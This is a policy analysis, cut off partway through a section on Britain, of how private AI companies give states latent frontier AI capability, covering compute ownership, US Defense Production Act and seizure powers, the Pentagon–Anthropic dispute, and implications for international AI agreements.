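# Private AI companies as a state's latent AI capability: nationalization, compelled production and international agreements

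## How can private companies leave a state with an AI capability it has renounced?

A state's latent AI capability is the frontier AI it does not have but could acquire fairly quickly from resources within its reach. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do nearly all of that work. They own most of the specialised chips, employ most of the researchers and keep the finished models, while governments mostly buy, fund and regulate. Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would stop or cap frontier AI development. A government that signed one might still have latent capability through its country's companies. How much depends on what the law lets it order or take, what a takeover would yield, and how long the process would last.

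Suppose a state signs an agreement renouncing frontier AI and closes its frontier programme. It still hosts a private domestic AI company that sells coding assistants and translation tools, a large data centre that runs them, and several hundred researchers who know how to train a large model. None of this breaches the agreement. If the government changed its mind in a crisis, it would start with working chips, researchers who already work together, and a permitted model that could be developed into a forbidden one.

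France has not renounced AI capability, but it hosts a company of roughly this kind, the developer Mistral AI. Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, for its own data centre, according to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026). It raised another €3 billion in equity in September 2026, according to *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d'euros pour étendre sa « couche d'IA souveraine »* (LeMagIT, 2026). It has also sold computing capacity it has not built yet, and *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts among the buyers.

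### Latency, hedging and breakout time

The term "latency" comes from the study of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan, treats it as a question of how quickly a government could build a weapon if it chose to. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) instead counts a state as latent once it has a working plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium and has not used it to acquire weapons. Sagan's version suits AI better, because no single plant would establish whether a state has a latent AI capability. Latency here means the ability to acquire a renounced capability fairly quickly from resources already within the state's reach.

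Nuclear latency is common and legal. Whitlark and Mehta count 32 states that have had it. Ten went on to build weapons, and 17 more had a weapons programme at some point. The other five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) had only a civilian nuclear industry. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids none of the underlying technology, and outsiders can seldom be sure what a state means to do with an enrichment plant, particularly since intentions change.

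Hedging is keeping latency on purpose, as insurance against a change in circumstances, so two states could own identical plants and only one of them be hedging. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* used the term in explaining why the dozens of nuclear powers that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. Some states had stopped short of a bomb without giving up the option.

Japan is the standard example. Samuels and Schoff, in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, quote a 1969 foreign ministry study which concluded that Japan would keep the economic and technical potential to produce nuclear weapons whether or not it joined the NPT. Japan joined and also built up the full fuel cycle, including a privately owned reprocessing plant. According to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the country had 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, with only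 9.9 tons held in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found no sign that any nuclear material in Japan had been diverted from peaceful use.

Even with documents like the 1969 study, scholars disagree about what to call Japan's position. Samuels and Schoff see a hedge, in which Japan relies on a nuclear guarantee from the United States and keeps a technical base at home in case the guarantee fails. They also cite Llewelyn Hughes, who rejects the label "hedging" but grants that a Japanese weapon remains possible. IRSEM, a French military research institute, has published the view that Tokyo cultivates its latency and uses it for diplomatic leverage. A state can therefore comply with every rule for half a century and open its records every year while its neighbours still argue about its purpose.

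Latency can be measured as breakout time, which in nuclear usage commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that every country has such a timeline. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) treats the remaining work, such as casting the metal and building a detonation system, as a separate estimate, because a state with the material does not yet have a weapon. For AI, it is more useful to define breakout time broadly, as the time from a decision to abandon a restraint to having the restrained capability. An AI equivalent of the narrower definition would cover only the time a government needs to obtain chips and would omit the training that has to follow.

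### Who owns the inputs

A frontier model needs six things, and they rarely have the same owner.

| Input | What it contributes | Who usually holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | The specialised chips, and the work they can do, for training and running models | Cloud companies, which rent it out; some developers own theirs |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them and suitable chips can run it | The developer, on its own or rented servers; for open-weight models, anyone who downloads them |
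| Code | The software that trains and serves the model | The developer, as a trade secret |
| Data | Text, images, human feedback and practice tasks | The developer, partly under licence from others |
| Staff | Knowing which methods work, and rescuing a training run that goes wrong | Nobody; employees can resign or emigrate |
| Power | Electricity for chips and cooling | Utilities and grid operators, sometimes a plant on the site |

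Compute is the easiest of these for outsiders to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity at 80% in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The total power of government and university clusters also grew, by 1.8-fold a year, but that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. The 80% figure is approximate. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate in *GPU Clusters* that the dataset behind it covers only 10–20% of the world's existing cluster performance, though they believe the overall distribution is broadly representative.

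A second count, based on chip purchases rather than a list of known clusters, gives a similar result. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments outside the United States support "sovereign AI" projects, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that these also appear to belong mostly to companies.

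OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using compute equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip that serves as the unit of measure), and Anthropic about 1.19 million, nearly all of it from cloud providers. A government that took over either company would get its model weights, code and staff, but for the chips it would get only a rental contract, possibly with a provider in another country.

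Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, and that much of it serves cloud customers, advertising systems and similar uses. A state with no frontier developer may therefore still host many chips suitable for frontier AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can access many AI supercomputers remotely, so the location of chips is a poor guide to who uses them.

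Mistral's reserve is modest today compared with these figures. Even if each of the 13,800 chips it bought in March did the work of five H100s, which is a generous assumption, together they would provide about 4% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The gigawatt of capacity that Mistral has pre-sold would be much larger, at about half of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI's whole fleet drew at that time, but it is an open question whether Mistral can build it.

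### The "AI latency" proposal

Some analysts want states to build such a reserve deliberately. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) argues that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, citing an estimate that a fully European technology stack would take $300 billion and a decade of investment. It also argues that simply adopting American models would leave Europe with no fallback if access stopped. The paper proposes "AI latency", a standing capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, and names Japan's nuclear industry as the clearest precedent.

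The plan rests on a coalition of willing countries, each with a national base. For France, they suggest, that base might be Mistral. For Germany it might be the Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that excels in software maintenance, and for Britain an enlarged version of one of its government AI units. On top of these bases come five elements:

- a flagship programme, in a permanent laboratory, to adapt leading open-weight models and to distil them, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one;
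- shared datasets, and enough compute on home soil for serious training runs;
- people who know every stage of building a model, from data engineering to safety;
- government purchasing of open-source AI, with regular practice at switching suppliers;
- an agreed trigger, on the pattern of NATO's mutual-defence clause, that starts the ramp-up.

Ward-Jackson and McBride want to insure against the loss of foreign models, for example through sudden export restrictions or a cut in the online access on which critical sectors depend. They do not have an AI treaty in mind. If their coalition joined one, however, its treaty partners would see a permanent team, a training cluster and a prepared plan for using both in an emergency, which would look like a hedge. The stated purpose would do little to reassure them, because the same assets would serve for insurance or hedging and the purpose could change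 after an election.

The proposal asks for capacity that is explicitly below the frontier, and adapting someone else's open-weight model requires much less than training a record-breaking one. A treaty partner might reasonably tolerate the first activity and object to the second. But the proposal does not separate them firmly, because the ramp-up may extend to building a full-scale general-purpose model, using the same engineers and data centre. Ward-Jackson and McBride also count it as a merit that these assets would pay for themselves in peacetime, but that would make it hard for a treaty partner to ask for the reserve to be dismantled.

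### Five routes from company to state

A government can gain the use of a company's assets in five ways, which differ in who owns the assets afterwards and whether the company can refuse.

The mildest route is a voluntary contract. The ministry in the opening example pays the national AI company to train a model, and the company agrees. The company's ownership does not change, and the government needs no special power. A partner in the international agreement could easily overlook this route because AI companies routinely sell to governments. In a real emergency, the company's board might need little persuading.

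A state can control a company informally, without formally taking it over. It may hold shares or a board seat, place officials inside the company, or hint to its managers that a licence or a large contract depends on their cooperation. There may be no written order for an inspector to find. Informal control also overlaps with ordinary regulation, so the two sides could honestly disagree about whether it exists.

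Under compelled production, a legal order obliges a company to make or supply something, such as a model or a block of computing time. The state receives the product, but the company stays in private hands, and its own managers and engineers still do the work on the machines they know.

Under requisition, a state takes property or the use of it, usually temporarily and with compensation. It could requisition an AI company's data centre and perhaps the files that contain the model weights. It cannot requisition the researchers in the same way, because they are not the company's property.

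Nationalization transfers ownership of the whole company to the state, which takes on the company's obligations along with its assets. In a case like Mistral's, the obligations would include a loan for the chips and commitments to customers who have already bought capacity. Employees could still resign after the transfer.

The most coercive route may not be the most productive. A contract or a production order leaves the organisation intact, which preserves much of the company's value. Requisition and nationalization give the state firmer control of the property but may drive away the people who make it useful. Governments can also combine routes, starting with a shareholding and a contract and holding a production order in reserve. An agreement that banned only state-owned AI programmes would cover nationalization but not most of the other routes.

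### Four conditions

A company can serve as a state's reserve of AI capability only if four conditions hold at the same time.

The government first needs legal access, so either the company must consent or the government must have a power that covers what it wants. A statute written for steel or vaccines may not cover model weights or allow the government to order a company to train a model it has never made.

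A state also needs physical control, because a valid order achieves little if the state cannot reach what the order covers. Model weights are files, and a company can move or delete them much faster than a court can enforce an order. Staff and machines are also spread across borders. *Mistral AI installe à Singapour son siège Asie-Pacifique, tourné vers l'IA souveraine* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that Mistral has opened an Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore as an extension of its scientific hub. A French order to the parent company would not by itself bring the people there back to a laboratory in France.

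Third, the assets must be usable for the purpose. Chips installed in small groups to serve chatbot users may lack the fast connections that a large training run needs. A state that has a model's weights, but not the code or the people who understand it, can run the model but will find it hard to improve. A seizure can also disrupt relations with customers and suppliers. According to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), Microsoft has committed to using part of Mistral's European capacity, and the critical chips come from an American supplier. A government that seized the data centre would be evicting Microsoft and might lose access to replacement parts from the chip supplier.

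Last, the state needs enough time to finish before the crisis ends and before its treaty partners can respond. Companies make their largest difference here. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses data centre construction times to work out how much notice a state should give before leaving an AI agreement. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest build-out of a frontier data centre so far took about four. Finke settles on four months' notice. A renouncing state whose companies already run a suitable data centre does not have to wait for one to be built.

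A state's breakout time may also shrink while everyone complies with the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, assuming that installed compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years in, it would need 5.74 months. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on chips accumulating during the pause. Companies buy chips for ordinary business reasons, and unless the agreement also limits those purchases, they would shorten their government's breakout time without the government deciding anything.

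## What can the United States government order from an AI company, or take from it?

A company adds to a state's reserve only if the government has legal access to it. American law best shows how far such access can go, because it gives the government more developed powers over private industry than other countries' laws do, and it is the only law that has been tested in a dispute with a frontier AI company. The American reserve is also the largest, since American companies own most of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace. The United States has not renounced frontier AI, but its present powers give a fair idea of what it could call on if it did.

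Broadly, a president can order a good deal from an AI company and can seize rather little.

### The powers in the Defense Production Act

Most of the government's power to give orders comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I covers orders, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains various provisions, including the power to demand information.

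A president can use the Act for "national defense", a term that covers energy production, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure as well as military programmes. Presidents have used it for goods ranging from missiles to baby formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties have made it a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. With a definition this broad, a government that wanted an AI system in a crisis would have little trouble justifying this as national defence.

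**Priority orders.** Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to perform a government contract before any other. A federal agency attaches a rating and a delivery date to its order, and the company must fill that order before unrated ones. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this the Act's workhorse and points out that agencies already use it to buy software and IT services. An AI developer would have to serve the government's requests before those of other customers. The government would still pay, and it would get the same product as everybody else.

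**Compelled acceptance.** The president can also require a company to accept and perform a contract it does not want, if he finds it capable of doing the work. This is the main American form of compelled production, but its scope is disputed. According to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, think they can make a company accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily produce. Baker thinks the Defense Production Act would have to grant that power clearly, and that it does not.

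**Allocation.** The president may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The Truman administration used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Baker finds that presidents have otherwise rarely used it since the Korean War. The president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that there is no less disruptive way to meet the need.

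Allocation could matter a great deal for compute. The Commerce Department's rules allow a "set-aside", which requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. A set-aside addressed to a cloud company could keep part of a data centre free for a government training run. The department could also use allocation to restrict AI training, because the rules let it cap how much of a resource goes to a particular use. President Trump has said existing law is enough to rein in dangerous AI. Experts reply that nobody has tested these tools on frontier models, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026).

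Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand whatever information he needs to administer the Act. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 to require AI companies to report on training runs, model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The power remains even though the order has been revoked, and the government could use it to locate chips and model weights before ordering or taking anything. Most information collected this way must stay confidential, which could make it difficult to share the inventory with a treaty partner.

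A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the threat of prison may deter its executives. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, expects that a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can be granted within days. The Act also protects a company that obeys from damages claims by customers whose contracts it breaks as a result, so those contracts would be a weak excuse for refusing.

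### Items a company does not supply

Under Commerce Department rules, a company may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, or from a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale (15 C.F.R. 700.13(c)). It may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A model that a developer kept strictly for internal research would seem to fall under this last exception.

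These exceptions apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, so an administration can remove them without asking Congress. The company would then have to argue from the Defense Production Act itself, as Baker does, that Congress never authorised orders for products a company does not make. It could cite the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently relied on that doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that the Act's whole purpose is to let presidents direct the economy, so courts should read it more generously than they read the law behind the tariffs.

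### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act an expiry date from the beginning. Four of its titles are no longer in force, including Title II, which allowed the president to requisition property and lapsed in 1953. Congress has kept the other three through repeated renewals, and the Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorisations of provisions of the Act. Even so, the main powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025.

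Since then Congress has extended the Act a few months at a time, first to 30 January 2026 and then, in the annual defence policy law, to 30 September. The latest extension came in a stopgap spending measure. The draft text of its additional provisions, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. The measure became law on 2 September after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

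As of 3 December, Congress had still not passed another stopgap. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were preparing to combine one with the new defence policy bill. Most of the Act's powers will end on 11 December unless that package or another bill changes the date.

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the Act for longer, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would allow a president to use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present, a president needs only to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defence.

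This would restrict the government in a commercial dispute, such as one over the terms on which the Pentagon buys software. It would matter less in a crisis that might lead a state to abandon an AI agreement, because the president himself declares the national emergency. But he would have to do so publicly, and treaty partners would notice. H.R. 7688 would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000 and create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI.

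A lapse in the Act should give treaty partners little reassurance. Congress can revive the Act in a single vote, as it did in November 2025, and would have strong reason to act quickly in a crisis. Some military orders could also continue during a lapse, because the Commerce Department's priority rules are partly based on two older statutes with no expiry date, 10 U.S.C. 4882 and 50 U.S.C. 3816.

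### Three demands

The Act's reach depends on what the government asks for. Rozenshtein distinguishes demands for an existing product from demands for a new one, and the government's legal risk rises as a demand moves from the first towards the second.

The government's position is very strong if it only wants its orders filled before other customers' orders, since priority orders for existing products are routine. But it gains little from placing such an order with an AI developer. If the United States had renounced frontier AI, its companies would be selling only permitted models, and a priority order would only get the government one of those models sooner.

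A priority order to a cloud company would be more useful. Cloud companies ordinarily rent out computing time, so one could hardly claim that it does not supply the item. The government could order several months on a large cluster and have its own staff, or a willing contractor's, train a model there. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so such an order could displace them from machines they depend on. The government could therefore use the Act's most secure power to get compute, which is slow to build, but not the people who know how to use it.

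The government might also want an existing model without the developer's usage terms, the contract clauses that forbid certain applications. Both sides would have a decent argument. The government can say that the weights and capabilities are unchanged, that only the conditions of sale differ, and that the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. The developer can reply that its restrictions are part of the service, that it sells an unrestricted version to nobody, and that the government is therefore ordering a new product. Bullock thinks neither argument is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

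The third demand is that the developer train a new model, or retrain an existing one to remove its built-in restraints. This looks much more like a new product. The government's one textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Baker's reading, the major questions doctrine and a precedent all weigh against it. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant the power the government wanted. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a law for filling procedural gaps, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, though it might still lose.

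A developer could also invoke the First Amendment, arguing that its decisions about how to train a model are editorial choices and that an order to train it differently would be compelled speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends, and it is unclear how it would apply to training a model.

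If an international agreement stopped American companies from making frontier models, a president acting without Congress would have a weaker case for ordering one. Several companies now make these models as ordinary products. Once they had stopped, the president would be ordering something they did not supply, and any law that carried out the agreement would probably forbid the work. Congress could remove these obstacles with a new statute, so the protection would last only as long as Congress supported the agreement.

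### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government came close to testing one of these demands. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon accepted those terms at first, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

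Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company agreed by that Friday. Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought the demand was most likely for Claude without the contractual restrictions, which would put the demand in the contested middle of the range. He also noted that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. By then, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

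Anthropic held to its position despite the threat, and negotiations failed. The Pentagon then took a different measure, designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a supplier's products on security grounds. It made two designations under separate legal authorities, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

Anthropic won the first ruling in August, when a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national-security risk. Judge Neomi Rao joined him,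 and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The decision supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). There is some reason to expect a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, by Morse's count in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

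No court ruled on the Defense Production Act. Both lawsuits were about the supply-chain designations. It is still unsettled, as it was in February, whether a president can order a developer to drop its usage terms.

The designation is an odd way for a state to secure a reserve of AI capability, because it pushes a company's model out of government systems when the government had wanted more of it. It is also hard to reconcile with the original threat, since an order under the Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national defence, as Rozenshtein remarks, while the designation treats it as a danger. The designation is more useful as a warning to other companies. Anthropic argued in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. If that is right, the next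 company may well sign a contract, which would give the government its model without an order that a treaty partner could discover.

The case also suggests that one company's refusal does little to reduce the AI capability available to the government. The Pentagon failed to get what it wanted from Anthropic, but it could buy from Anthropic's competitors on its preferred terms. A government would have a much bigger problem if every capable developer refused, or if there were only one and it refused.

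### The report about Nvidia

The *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had considered using the Act in November 2026 to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Pentagon replied that the discussions "never happened", according to Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*. Huang had resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair, amid allegations about a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The company reinstated him 11 days later.

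The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the Act does not let a president choose a private company's managers. One unnamed official told the *Post* that the government could instead use the Act to shift more of Nvidia's production to military projects, which would cut into its potential profits. If Nvidia's board believed the government would do this, it might prefer to reinstate Huang.

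The Pentagon denies the account, so it is weak evidence. But Trump has openly said that he was in touch with the board and "convinced them" to bring Huang back, although the board had earlier insisted that it was not considering his return. This is informal control over the leadership of the company that supplies most of the world's AI chips. It involved no production order, so an assessment of the American reserve based only on statutes would miss it.

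### Seizing a plant

The Defense Production Act no longer lets a president take a company's property. Two other statutes do, both written with factories in mind.

| | 10 U.S.C. 4882 | 50 U.S.C. 3816 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | In war, or when war is imminent | When the president decides that national security requires prompt delivery |
| What the government may order | Products or materials that the company usually makes or could make | Articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, or for the atomic energy programme |
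| Role of Congress | No notice needed | Armed services committees must have notice of large orders |
| What allows a seizure | The company refuses to give the order precedence, to make what the government ordered, or to sell at a reasonable price | The company refuses or fails to fill the order as required |
| What the government may seize | A plant that makes arms or necessary military supplies, or could readily convert to making them | Any plant, mine or other facility of the company |
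| Payment | Fair and just compensation for goods, and a fair rental for a plant | Fair and just compensation |

Under either statute, the president may take possession of a facility, such as a data centre, only after the government has placed an order and the company has refused or failed to fill it. This can happen quickly, because an order can set a short deadline and the company may refuse it the same day.

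It is doubtful whether either law fits AI. A data centre is easier to describe as a "facility" than as a plant that manufactures supplies, so 50 U.S.C. 3816 looks like the better match for the building. But the government would also have to show that a trained model is an "article" or a "material", and that Congress had authorised its purchase exclusively for the armed forces. That would be hard to show for a general-purpose model that millions of people use, and easier for a version that the Pentagon had commissioned for itself.

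Ownership also complicates seizure. If OpenAI refused an order, most of the chips it uses would be in buildings belonging to cloud companies that had not refused one. The government would have to place separate orders with those companies, and could seize the chips only if they refused. More probably they would comply, and the government would get the chips by compelled production.

Both statutes provide for possession and use. Neither transfers a company's shares or ends its existence, so in the terms used earlier they allow requisition, but nationalization would need a new Act of Congress. They also give the government no power over employees.

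### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, President Truman relied on his general powers, rather than a statute, to order his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers' union was about to strike in the middle of the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

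Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. Two statutes, the law that is now 50 U.S.C. 3816 and the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, then allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either, and described the procedure in the Defense Production Act as too cumbersome for the emergency. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a power to seize plants in labour disputes, and had decided against it. In Black's view, the president's position as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

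Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, weakest when he acts against its expressed or implied will, and uncertain, in a "zone of twilight", when Congress has been silent. A president who seized a data centre today without meeting the statutory conditions would be in much the same position as Truman. His case would be even weaker if Congress had also passed a law carrying out an agreement to renounce frontier AI and he seized a company to build it anyway.

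*Youngstown* is a strong legal limit, but it may be a poor practical one for software. Truman gave his order on 8 April and the Court ruled against the government on 2 June, so the owners got their mills back in roughly the same condition. With model weights, eight weeks would give the government ample time to make copies. A court could order it to delete them, but the company and the country's treaty partners would have difficulty confirming that it had. An injunction in the first few days would therefore protect the company far more than a Supreme Court victory two months later.

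### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Courts generally set the amount at market value, meaning the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a developer would have good grounds to claim payment if the government took its weights and code.

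These assets would be hard to value. A model worth a great deal in January may be worth much less by December, when competitors have overtaken it. If the government took only a copy, the developer could still sell access to the original, so the two sides would argue over what it had lost. Compensation for a whole company could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. By comparison, the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for all its Defense Production Act activities in fiscal year 2027, and officials described that money as a plan to modernise and expand industrial capacity across chemicals, minerals and munitions.

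However, the duty to compensate owners is unlikely to slow a seizure. The Constitution lets the government pay afterwards as long as the owner has a reliable way to claim the money, and an owner can sue for it in the Court of Federal Claims. The cost may deter a government considering nationalization in calm times, but in an emergency it would seize the company first and leave later governments to pay.

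### Shares and voluntary agreements

A government can avoid most of these difficulties by buying shares in a company. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder. According to the company's filings, the purchase was made under section 303 of the Defense Production Act. That section allows purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production, but it does not mention shareholdings. Some members of Congress have asked for more information about the legal basis for the deal.

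H.R. 7688 would settle the matter by permitting such investments within limits. The government could not use the Act to buy shares that would bring its holding to 15% or more of a company's equity. The official who manages the Act's fund would first have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on commercially reasonable terms. After the purchase, the government would have to try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

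These conditions would stop the government from buying a stake in any AI developer that private investors are eager to finance. It would have more room to buy in a downturn, when a developer or data-centre builder might be short of money and welcome a government shareholder. The cap would apply only to purchases under the Act. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel by converting grants and other funding awarded under different laws, so H.R. 7688 would not have prevented it from taking more.

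A minority stake gives the government some influence over a company, because officials have a reason to ask questions, managers have a reason to answer, and the company has more to lose from a quarrel. The stake does not entitle the government to the company's weights or let it order a training run over the board's objections. Title III money can bring similar influence without any shares. For example, a purchase commitment could pay a cloud company to keep spare capacity that the government might call on later. A treaty partner would have trouble telling whether that was industrial policy or hedging.

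Administrations can also reach agreements with AI companies. The Trump administration concluded an accord with the AI industry in September 2026, and on September 29 Trump and AI executives briefed reporters outside the West Wing after a meeting on AI, as Cook records. Because such an accord depends on consent, the government needs no finding of scarcity or declaration of emergency. An accord cannot compel an unwilling company, but it gives officials and executives a working relationship before a crisis begins.

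The Defense Production Act also provides this route, by letting the government organise voluntary agreements among companies and giving participants a defence against antitrust claims, so that competitors could pool chips or divide up a project. It also provides for a National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of industry executives whom the government can call into service in an emergency. H.R. 7688 would open the pool to private persons with "unique expertise", who would volunteer, train and work temporarily for the government. These could presumably include AI researchers. This would partly fill a gap that no seizure statute can, because it would bring in people who had already agreed to serve. The provision on voluntary agreements is one of the few in the Act with no expiry date, so it will still be in force on 12 December whatever Congress does about the rest.

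## What powers do other states have over the AI companies they host?

Most states that might renounce frontier AI have nothing as developed as the Defense Production Act. They have general emergency laws, often from the early Cold War, and laws written for a single industry when it ran into trouble. The best recent evidence of how they use such laws comes from steel, gas, oil and simple computer chips. In these cases governments took control quickly, once within a day, and usually to stop a foreign owner from closing operations or moving them abroad. A state abandoning an AI agreement would need more than continued operation, because the company would have to make a model it had not made before.

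### The United Kingdom

Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, allows ministers to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. The regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can do, including confiscating property with or without compensation. They could name model weights explicitly, so a minister would not have to argue about whether weights are property. The regulations cannot conscript people for military service or ban strikes. They lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them, but ministers can make new ones.

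The conditions for using these powers are harder to meet. A rival state's lead in AI is not obviously an emergency under the Act, and ministers must also believe that existing law would be too slow or too weak. Even in the coronavirus pandemic, which plainly qualified as an emergency, the government did not use these powers and instead had Parliament pass a new Act.

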